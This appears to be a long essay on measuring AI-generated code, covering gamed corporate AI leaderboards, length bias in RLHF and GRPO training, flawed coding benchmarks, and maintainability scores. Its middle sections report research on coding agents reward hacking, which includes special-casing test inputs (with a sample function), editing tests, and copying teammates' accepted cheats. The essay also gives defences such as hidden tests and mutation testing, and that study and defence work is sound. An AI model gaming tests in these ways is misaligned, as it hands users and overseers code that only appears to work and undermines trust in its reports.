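Amazon later withdrew Kirorank. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* quotes a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Most of these accounts rely on the Financial Times's unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how common the gaming was, but Treadwell's message suggests that management thought it was real and expensive. Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments", which The Decoder explains as AI-generated code that is useful. That is a better measure if Amazon can reliably tell which code is useful.

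A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers. Roytburg reports that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Much of that was probably text that agents read and reread while working. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended the idea behind such rankings, saying that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of their salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Even if that is true, other engineers wouldn't necessarily become more productive by spending as much. The best engineer may use many tokens because they have many good ideas to try, in which case a token target would be an example of causal Goodhart.

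There is a reasonable argument for rewarding AI use. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticized Amazon's leaderboard but also told Roytburg that most people will not change how they work without an incentive. A limited target provides that incentive better than a ranking. Amazon also wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and a developer who has already done so that week gains nothing toward that target by running another pointless task, though it would still help them on a leaderboard. Even the weekly target measures only whether people open the tool, which is why Third Bit calls high adoption a procurement outcome.

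By the summer many companies had reversed course. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped employees' token spending. According to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026), AT&T began limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, and Meta was reportedly cutting back too. Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's Ratings told the Associated Press that "it's very easy to create something you don't need with AI" (ABC News, *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades*, 2026).

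The companies noticed the problem quickly because wasted tokens appear on a bill. Unnecessary lines of code slow maintenance for years without appearing on one, so a company that rewarded lines might take much longer to notice.

Some companies have set targets for the share of code that AI writes. In August 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that AI wrote about a third of the company's code and that the goal was 50% by the end of the quarter (Fortune, 2025). Ten days later he put the share at about 40%. He had also fired employees who did not comply with an order to start using AI tools, according to The Block's *Brian Armstrong says about 40% of Coinbase's daily code is AI-generated* (2025), so staff had good reason to take the goal seriously.

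A target for the share of code written by AI encourages longer code even though it does not mention length. Suppose people write 600 lines and AI writes 400, a share of 40%. The team can reach 50% by having AI write 100 of the lines that people used to write, or by having it add 200 lines that nobody needs.

Meta's goal for the share of code written with AI applies to the organization responsible for Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger, according to People Matters, which cites Business Insider's reading of internal documents. Some accounts suggest that the goal covers more of the company. A division that builds AI infrastructure had targets of 50% to 80%.

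In December 2025 Galen Hunt, an engineer at Microsoft, advertised a job on a team that wanted to replace all of the company's C and C++ code by 2030. The team's goal was an explicit line target, "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", according to the text of the post in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*. After an outcry, Hunt explained that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows with AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft engineer sparks debate with goal to eliminate C and C++*.

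Hunt's target is less open to padding than it sounds, because the team would be translating existing code. If it counts the lines it replaces, writing longer replacements does not help. The pace is a bigger concern. A million lines in 160 working hours is more than 100 lines a minute, which is faster than any engineer can review, so the result would depend almost entirely on automatic checks.

### Reward models that prefer long answers

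Language models can learn to write at length even when nobody sets a length target. This can happen through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. If people chose longer answers slightly more often, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself.

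*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. The researchers trained a small language model on three kinds of data: answers to general questions, answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, and conversations. Answers got longer in all three. The researchers then compared answers of similar length from before and after training to see how much of the increase in reward remained.

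They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length, with the highest score at a set length longer than the model's usual answers. To compare the two methods, they had simulated judges, built on OpenAI's models, choose between answers from before and after training.

| Data | Average tokens before and after standard training | Share of reward gain left at similar length | Wins over the original model, standard training | Wins over the original model, length-only reward |
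|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A formula that scored answers only by length did about as well as a model trained on human preferences. The judges may also have favored longer answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original model to each general question. These answers won only 48% of comparisons, although they were longer on average than answers from the model trained on the length formula. Training for length must have changed something else, perhaps by making answers more descriptive. The bias toward length is hard to remove because length and quality are sometimes related.

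For the general questions, the researchers tried to remove the length bias from the data by balancing the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The reward model's scores then stopped rising with length, but its accuracy in predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of what the model had learned about those choices seems to have been that people favored longer answers.

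The percentages are a poor guide to current systems, because these models had seven billion parameters, tiny by the standards of late 2026, and developers have known about the problem for three years. Results on the technical questions, the closest of the three to programming, depended least on length. The researchers suggest this is partly because the original answers were already close to the maximum length.

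### Length bias in GRPO

For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score doesn't depend on length, so λ in the earlier formula is zero. But Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, still favoured longer wrong answers because of how it divided up the penalty.

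GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes every token more likely in above-average answers and less likely in below-average ones. The original version of GRPO divides the answer's advantage by the answer's length to set how strongly each token is adjusted.

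Suppose two wrong answers each receive a penalty of 1, split evenly among its tokens. Each token is penalised 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer a tenth as strongly, and over many rounds the model learns to write longer answers when it is wrong. When answers of these lengths are correct, a bonus of 1 gives each token 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one, which favours brevity.

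Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias while examining DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose responses had grown steadily longer during training. Many researchers took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its own work. They were treating length as evidence of what they hoped to find, much as managers do with line counts. Liu and colleagues argued that some of the growth might come from the division by length.

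They also checked five open-source implementations of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). All five divide by length in the same way, though PPO's published formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from an earlier stage of training, where it does no harm because every text has the same length. If so, programmers unintentionally built a reward for longer wrong answers into widely used software.

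The paper's correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of by the length of each answer, and stops dividing by the standard deviation. With a constant of 1,000 and the same starting penalty of 1, every token in both wrong answers gets a penalty of 0.001. The penalties add up to 0.1 for the short answer and 1 for the long one, so a longer wrong answer no longer gets a smaller penalty per token.

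Liu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses became longer under both methods as the model improved, but under GRPO they kept getting longer after progress had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the tests much shorter, with similar accuracy.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation, as it also found a length bias in GRPO and traced much of it to training on incorrect responses. With a simpler training method, the model likewise wrote longer outputs when it learned from both correct and incorrect answers than from correct ones alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated an experiment with the corrected method and found the same trends in performance, which suggests that developers can remove the bias with little loss in performance.

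Other methods handle length differently. DAPO, also from 2025, gives every token in a batch of answers the same weight and penalizes answers that approach the maximum length. The slightly older RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, presents DAPO, RLOO and Dr. GRPO as repairs to GRPO. It recommends Dr. GRPO to developers who see response length gradually rising while accuracy stays flat. Anyone evaluating a model during training can watch for the same pattern.

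### From long responses to long code

These experiments measured response length on questions, conversations and mathematics, so they do not show that the same training makes programs longer. Longer reasoning might even shorten the code, if the model uses it to find a simpler method.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies, published up to October 2026, of ways to improve AI-generated code. Kadam considers both reward models and GRPO plausible causes of verbose code, but knew of no study that had directly measured whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code. The review describes work on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, in which modest cuts to a model's reasoning often left its success rate on standard tasks unchanged. This suggests that some of the reasoning was unnecessary, but it doesn't show how reasoning affects the length of the code.

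Researchers could settle part of the question by training two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, one with GRPO's division by length and one with division by a constant, and then counting the logical lines in the solutions that pass. Training a third copy with an explicit bonus for lines would show how strongly models respond to a reward for code length itself.

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards for training four small coding models. One was for passing tests. The other four were for surface features other than length: the right output format, valid syntax, similarity to a reference solution, and a clean result from static checking, in which a program inspects code for errors without running it.

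The reward for valid syntax is the most informative here, because a program can be valid and do nothing useful. With that reward, the model DiffuCoder fell from solving 65.2% of the HumanEval exercises to 49.4%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to satisfy the narrow reward rather than solve the problem. Yet the same reward slightly improved another model, Qwen2.5-Coder, from 88.4% to 89.6%. Training DiffuCoder on the tests themselves also lowered its HumanEval score, to 59.1%, so the choice of proxy can't explain the whole decline. These results show that rewarding an easy proxy can damage a coding model, though the damage varies a lot between models, and a reward for lines of code might do the same.

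### The risks of rewarding brevity

An obvious response to verbose code is to make λ negative, so that each line costs points. This removes the incentive to pad, but it creates an incentive to delete anything that the tests do not check. Consider a function that takes money out of an account:

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative amount")
    return balance - amount
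```

The two middle lines guard against negative withdrawals. If every test withdraws a positive amount, the function still passes without them. Deleting them halves the function's length and, with λ at −0.1, raises its score from 0.996 to 0.998, but anyone who withdraws −50 then adds 50 to their balance.

GRPO can greatly enlarge the effect of a 0.002 difference in score. Suppose all the answers in a group pass the tests, but only half include the safeguard. The average score is 0.997 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so the advantages are −1 for answers with the safeguard and +1 for those without it. Wrong and correct answers would get the same advantages in a group where half the answers fail. Once a model passes the tests reliably, GRPO can therefore push as hard for leaving out the safeguard as it once pushed for correct code. It would enlarge the effect of a tiny bonus for extra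 lines in the same way. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it would keep the advantages at −0.001 and +0.001.

A fixed penalty per line is also unfair to large tasks. At λ = −0.1, a correct program scores 0.96 if it has 40 lines and 0 if it has 1,000, the same as an empty file. If a task needs more than 1,000 lines, a system scores higher by submitting nothing. If the evaluator counts physical lines, a system can also reduce the penalty by putting several statements on one line, which makes the code harder to read without making it simpler.

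Some evidence suggests that such problems occur in practice. Kadam's review reports that models trained on a single automatic measure of quality sometimes learned to write trivial code, in which a checker finds few faults. It also cites a comparison in which AI-generated solutions were shorter than the reference solutions but more complicated. Singhal and colleagues tried penalizing length in RLHF, and on two of their three kinds of data the training did not improve the model's reward. On the third, conversations, the training worked and cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated judges preferred the new answers to those from standard training only 44% of the time.

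Passing code is often longer than failing code, so a penalty on length can also discourage code that a program needs to be correct. It is safer to record length without scoring it, and to compare it only between programs that pass the same tests. If one is much shorter, a reviewer should check what it leaves out before calling it better.

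## Scoring correctness with tests

A score based on tests depends on what a program does when it runs, not on its length. Most coding benchmarks are scored this way, and a company can build its own benchmark from jobs its programmers have already finished. The scores are reliable only if the tests are sound. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support from two of the most cited coding benchmarks within five months, in both cases partly because the tests were faulty.

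### From a specification to a verdict

The evaluator starts by specifying the behavior. For the `positives` function used earlier, the specification could be "return the positive numbers in a list, in their original order". Each test then pairs an input with the result it should give:

```python
assert positives([3, -1, 2]) == [3, 2]
assert positives([0, 4]) == [4]
assert positives([]) == []
```

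An `assert` line stops the program with an error if the condition after it is false. The middle test checks zero because programmers can easily get that case wrong.

The agent being evaluated receives the specification but not the tests. After it submits its code, the evaluator copies the code into a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, and runs the tests there. Using a fresh container for every attempt keeps leftovers from one attempt from affecting the next. Cutting off the internet while the agent works stops it from downloading an already published fix.

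A task counts as solved only if all required tests pass. If the task is to change an existing program, these include regression tests, which check that existing features still work. For example, a patch that fixes the calendar but breaks the login page would fail.

This all-or-nothing rule is strict with good reason, because the one failed test in a hundred may be the one that checks passwords. But it also means that a single faulty test can reject a correct program. If each test independently has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, the program passes all 50 tests only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time.

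Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* when they used model-written tests to choose training data. Requiring two tests instead of one improved the model they trained, but requiring three or four made it worse, and the stricter filters removed a disproportionate share of hard problems. Accepting solutions that passed most of the tests worked better than requiring them to pass all, provided the tests were thorough. Someone evaluating systems can fix a bad test instead, which seems better than letting every program fail a few tests.

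### Pass@k

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one attempt per task leaves a lot to luck. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. The usual way to estimate it is to make n attempts, count the c that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number that passed all the required tests, and k is the number of attempts allowed, which can't exceed n. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. So C(n, k) is the number of groups of k attempts, C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups in which every attempt failed, and 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is the share of groups with at least one success.

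If a system makes 20 attempts at a task and passes 5 times, the formula gives 1 − 15/20 = 0.25 for k = 1. For k = 5, there are 15,504 possible groups of five attempts, of which 3,003 contain only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 3,003/15,504 ≈ 0.81. The shortcut 1 − 0.75⁵ gives 0.76. It treats 0.25 as the system's exact success rate and is too low on average.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks, so two systems with the same pass@1 can differ in how much they benefit from more attempts. If one system passes 5 times in 20 on every task, its pass@1 is 0.25 and its pass@5 is 0.81. If another solves a quarter of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, both figures are 0.25.

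Pass@5 is the relevant figure when someone can tell which of the five attempts works, for instance by running existing tests. A developer without tests would have to read all five patches, so pass@1 is more useful to them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, charts pass@1 for the DeepSWE benchmark, averaged over four runs of each task, and keeps pass@4 in the underlying data.

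### What happens to length

A pass rate gives length no weight (λ = 0), so adding a thousand unused lines to a correct program doesn't change its score. Deleting a safeguard doesn't raise the score either, but a system isn't penalized for omitting one that the tests don't cover.

For the same reason, tests cannot detect bloat. The thousand unused lines never run, so no test result depends on them. Cursor's two versions of SQLite from the Fable 5 runs got the same perfect score, though one was more than six times as long as the other. Tests also miss duplicated functions and misleading names, which is one reason maintainers often reject patches that pass.

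### Building tasks from real changes

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses the common design of giving a system the code from before a fix. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the pull request that resolved it (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

Two sets of tests grade the system's patch. One set fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix. The other consists of regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix.

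This design is clever because the tests take little extra work to obtain, and their failure on the old code proves that they can detect the original bug. But programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix. In a task from Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

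In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it re-examined 138 of those that its model o3 had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. These flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a system that failed them and solved all the others would score 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%.

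The answers had also leaked into training data. SWE-bench uses public code, which many developers use to train their models, and every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro uses longer tasks from a wider set of repositories, some private, and grades them in much the same way. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited those tasks and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

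An automatic filter checked the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then examined these in two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and inspecting the repository, before a researcher made the final judgment. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

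The faults fell into four main groups:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand an implementation detail that the prompt does not give | Good code fails |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests demand behavior that nobody could reasonably infer | Good code fails |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests | Code that follows the prompt fails |
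| Low-coverage tests | The tests leave part of the requested feature unchecked | Incomplete code passes |

The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for only 4.1%. Perhaps the agents' figure is lower because a wrongly passed patch doesn't leave an error message to investigate, as a wrongly failed one does. The true share of broken tasks may be higher than either count, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

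A pass rate of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, is surprisingly high for a benchmark with this many faults. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes came on broken ones. Low coverage was the main problem in only about 69 tasks, so it can't explain all of those passes. In the remaining cases, the models must have met requirements that the prompt left out or got wrong. They may have guessed them from the surrounding code or remembered the original fix. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it put an asterisk on the model's SWE-Bench Pro score because of evidence of memorization.

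Datacurve had reached a similar verdict in May. VentureBeat reports that SWE-Bench Pro's graders were wrong in about a third of the trials Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve had something to gain, since it makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. OpenAI's audit is more convincing because it contradicted OpenAI's own advice.

OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the old scores using only the sound tasks. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes what reviewers removed, which unstated details the tests require, and a separate score for any cleaner subset. This would be little extra work for a benchmark's makers, who have to collect most of that information anyway.

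### The benchmarks that replaced it

By autumn 2026, the leading companies were reporting results on other tests. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives scores on FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 from Anthropic's November 9 launch comparison. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* features Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI also reported FrontierCode 2.0 results for its newest models in November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

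DeepSWE addresses the faults of SWE-bench. Its 113 tasks were written for the benchmark and never became part of the projects they concern, so there is no published fix that a model could have memorized. A hand-written program grades each task by observable behavior, regardless of function names. FrontierCode, made by Cognition, combines tests with other checks, including limits on how many lines a patch may change and a model judge for code quality. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

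Old benchmarks can hide large differences. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which presents a coding model of that name, the company published these scores in September:

| Benchmark | SWE-2 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

SWE-2 leads on the version of Terminal-Bench that all three models have nearly solved, but scores less than half as high as GPT-6 Astra on the harder version. On DeepSWE, the two models differ by about one task out of 113.

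SWE-2 also did worse when FrontierCode became harder. Among the eight models compared in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it came third on version 1.1, with 50.0%, and sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%. Cognition may have tuned its model to the kind of task in the older version, or the model may simply be weaker on larger changes. The company deserves credit for publishing the result. But it keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks, so buyers have to trust a company that sells coding agents to grade its competitors.

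A model's score also depends on its settings. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, but Franzen notes that Fable ran at a very high reasoning effort and Carbon at a medium one. Some of the eight-point difference may come from the difference in effort.

### Passing without solving the task

The following function passes all three tests given earlier for `positives`:

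```python
def positives(numbers):
    answers = {(3, -1, 2): [3, 2], (0, 4): [4]}
    return answers.get(tuple(numbers), [])
```

The function `positives` looks up the expected answers for the test inputs and returns an empty list for any other input, so `positives([5])` gives the wrong result. Programmers call this special-casing. It is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. An agent that can edit the test files can pass even more easily by changing the tests.

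In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat to pass tests. They altered tests from existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and told the models to follow the specification and report flawed tests. A solution that followed the specification would fail the altered tests, so they counted every pass as cheating. When they changed one expected value in the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of repository tasks but only 2.9% of short programming problems.

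Strict instructions greatly reduced cheating. On another set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. These models are now more than a year old, and the rates apply to tasks that can't be solved honestly, so they are weak evidence about cheating on ordinary tasks. Still, OpenAI's audit suggests that impossible tasks are not rare in real benchmarks.

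Current models still do this, and they also learn it from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

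Much of the cheating started with one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. It is a natural instruction, and many evaluators must have written something similar.

Agents kept cheating even when the cheats were caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. They could see in the record a method that worked on the faulty test, however it was labelled. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two.

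The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often one would appear by itself in a company's team of agents. Even so, an evaluator who tests agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a team. When agents share a record, removing a rejected cheat seems safer than labeling it and leaving it there.

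### Defending the tests

Hiding the tests is the most effective defence. Zhong and colleagues found that it cut successful cheating to nearly zero, since an agent cannot special-case answers it has never seen. Hiding them also lowered honest performance, because the agents could no longer check their work. A reasonable compromise is to show the agent a few tests and grade it on others. An agent that passes the visible tests far more often than the hidden ones has probably written code to fit the examples.

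If agents need to see all the tests, the evaluator can make the test files read-only and restore the originals before grading. This stops agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code that special-cases the test inputs. Letting agents report a broken task and stop also reduced cheating in some models. GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of repository tasks fell from 54% to 9%.

More tests help only if they check different things. Testing a hundred lists of ordinary positive and negative numbers adds little to testing one such list. If a trusted version of the program exists, the evaluator can generate new inputs at random and compare the two programs' outputs. A Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that Cognition quotes similarly compares the agent's code with an established library on many kinds of graph. But random inputs often miss special cases. A thousand lists of ten whole numbers between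 minus one million and one million have only about a 0.5% chance of containing a zero, so the evaluator should add a list with a zero by hand.

The evaluator can check the tests by running them on deliberately broken programs, a technique called mutation testing. If `n > 0` in `positives` becomes `n >= 0`, at least one test should fail. Of the three tests above, only the one with a zero in it fails, so without that test the broken version would pass.

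Checking that a test fails on a broken program is informative only if the breakage is subtle. ProgramBench, released by Meta in May 2026, has agents rebuild a program that they can run but not read. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, each ProgramBench test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. This removes tests that any program would pass, but a test can fail on a dummy and still pass on a program with a small error.

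*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding check for both wrong code that passes and good code that fails. Each task's author plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, and loosens the grading if that solution fails. If an agent has to write its own tests, they must fail on the unfixed code.

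Finally, somebody should read a random sample of the solutions. Those that passed may contain special-casing or lack features, and those that failed may show that the tests are too strict. Even if a reviewer reads 30 passing solutions and finds nothing wrong, up to about 10% of all passing solutions could still be bad, at the 95% confidence level. Language models can read far more, but Zhong and colleagues found that the models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems and only 42% to 65% on repository tasks.

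## Measuring maintainability

Tests do not measure how hard a program is to change. An evaluator can estimate this quickly by looking for features of the code that usually make changes difficult. Having somebody make a change and seeing how difficult it is takes longer but is more convincing.

### Indirect measures

Duplicated code is harder to maintain because anyone who changes one copy has to find and change the others. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from doccano, a tool for labelling text. Its 2021 version had one function for deleting labels and a nearly identical one, in another file, for deleting comments. To log deletions, a programmer would have to edit both. Software can find such copies by comparing the structure of the code, but it easily misses two functions that do the same job in different ways.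 Copying is not always a mistake, since two pieces of code that look alike today may need to develop separately.

Cyclomatic complexity, McCabe's count of independent paths through a function, is usually one more than the number of decisions, such as `if` statements and loops. The loop version of `positives` contains a `for` and an `if`, so its complexity is 3. A function with a complexity of 30 needs many tests and is probably hard to follow. But the measure ignores nesting, so an easy-to-read flat list of 29 simple cases has the same complexity as 29 nested conditions. It also doesn't account for misleading names or code in the wrong file.

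Static-analysis tools such as Pylint and SonarQube report code that breaks a rule, for instance an unused variable or a function without a description. They are consistent and can check millions of lines, but a count of warnings gives a missing description the same weight as a likely crash. It is also easy to reduce the count without improving the code. In one part of the review, Kadam tested techniques for improving code, including having models revise their programs in response to an analyzer's warnings. The revised programs had fewer warnings than the best of several ordinary attempts but were no better on any other measure, and a model judge rated them lower for every model tested.

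Researchers can also track new code after it is merged. The survival rate is the share of added lines that are still unchanged after a set period, and churn is the share of code that people add or modify in that period. Both are hard to interpret, because a team may rewrite a feature either because it was badly made or because customers liked it and asked for more, and every line in an abandoned project survives regardless of its quality.

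### Agents extending their own code

None of these measures shows that a change was difficult. *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), comes closer by making agents repeatedly extend their own code. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints, each with new requirements.

In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searching by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that builds its first version around Python alone will have a lot to redo.

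The specifications describe only what the program must accept and return, so the agent has to choose the internal design. It never sees the tests. At each checkpoint, it starts in a fresh container with its earlier code but not its earlier conversation. In SWE-bench, by contrast, an agent makes one change to code that people designed and never has to build on that change.

Orlanski and colleagues report three pass rates. The strict rate is the share of checkpoints where the code passes all tests, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier tests, and the core rate covers only behavior that the specification states or shows. Among the 15 models in the paper, GPT 5.5 had the highest strict rate, at 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints), and the highest isolated rate, at 28.1%. Opus 4.6 had the highest core rate, at 67.3%. No model solved any problem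 from beginning to end.

The strict rate is harsh because an unrepaired mistake at one checkpoint makes every later checkpoint fail too. But the core rate, which ignores old mistakes unless they break the new feature, also fell, from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. The average cost of a checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2. Bad code may explain these changes, but the later checkpoints may also be harder. The benchmark can't separate the two explanations because no agent starts a late checkpoint from well-written code. Adding that comparison would give much stronger evidence about the effect of bad code.

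### Erosion and verbosity

The benchmark also scores the code itself at each checkpoint. The first score, structural erosion, measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function f gets a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC(f) is the function's cyclomatic complexity and SLOC(f) is its number of source lines. The square root keeps length from dominating. Erosion is then a share of the total mass:

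erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions, with complexities of 16, 4 and 4 and lengths of 100, 25 and 25 lines. Their masses are 16 × 10 = 160, 4 × 5 = 20 and 4 × 5 = 20. Only the first has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 160/200 = 0.80.

The cutoff at 10 can make the score change abruptly. If a programmer split the first function, which has 15 decisions, into one with 7 and another with 8, their complexities would be 8 and 9, and erosion would fall from 0.80 to 0. The split might improve the code, or it might leave two functions that make sense only when read together.

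The second score is verbosity, which Orlanski and colleagues define more narrowly than "code longer than its function needs":

verbosity = lines that a rule flags or that are duplicated / all lines of code

A line that meets both conditions counts once. The paper detects wasteful patterns with 137 rules for ast-grep, a tool that searches code by structure. One rule on the benchmark's leaderboard flags `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can write as `a < b < c`. Making that change can lower a program's verbosity score without changing its line count.

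Verbosity rose during 75.5% of the runs and erosion during 77%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In a problem called forge, the main function in the program written by the model Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. One helper function would have avoided most of this.

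Copying also caused the rise in verbosity. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of lines that broke a rule grew by only 0.3%, so the agents wrote individual lines about as well at the end as at the start.

### Comparison with human code

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same scores for 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents' code averaged 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.19 for the repositories, and 0.68 for erosion, compared with 0.34. The repositories' erosion varied little with popularity, averaging 0.33 for those with under 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 for those with at least 10,000.

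Human code deteriorates too. Verbosity rose in 68% of the repositories with enough history to check, not far below the agents' 75.5%, and erosion rose in 53%. The agents' scores rose much faster, with verbosity increasing by 0.0144 per checkpoint against a median of 0.0022 per step in the repositories. But these steps are not really comparable, because a checkpoint adds a major feature to a small program, while a step in a repository is the gap between two randomly sampled commits and may cover months of work on a large program.

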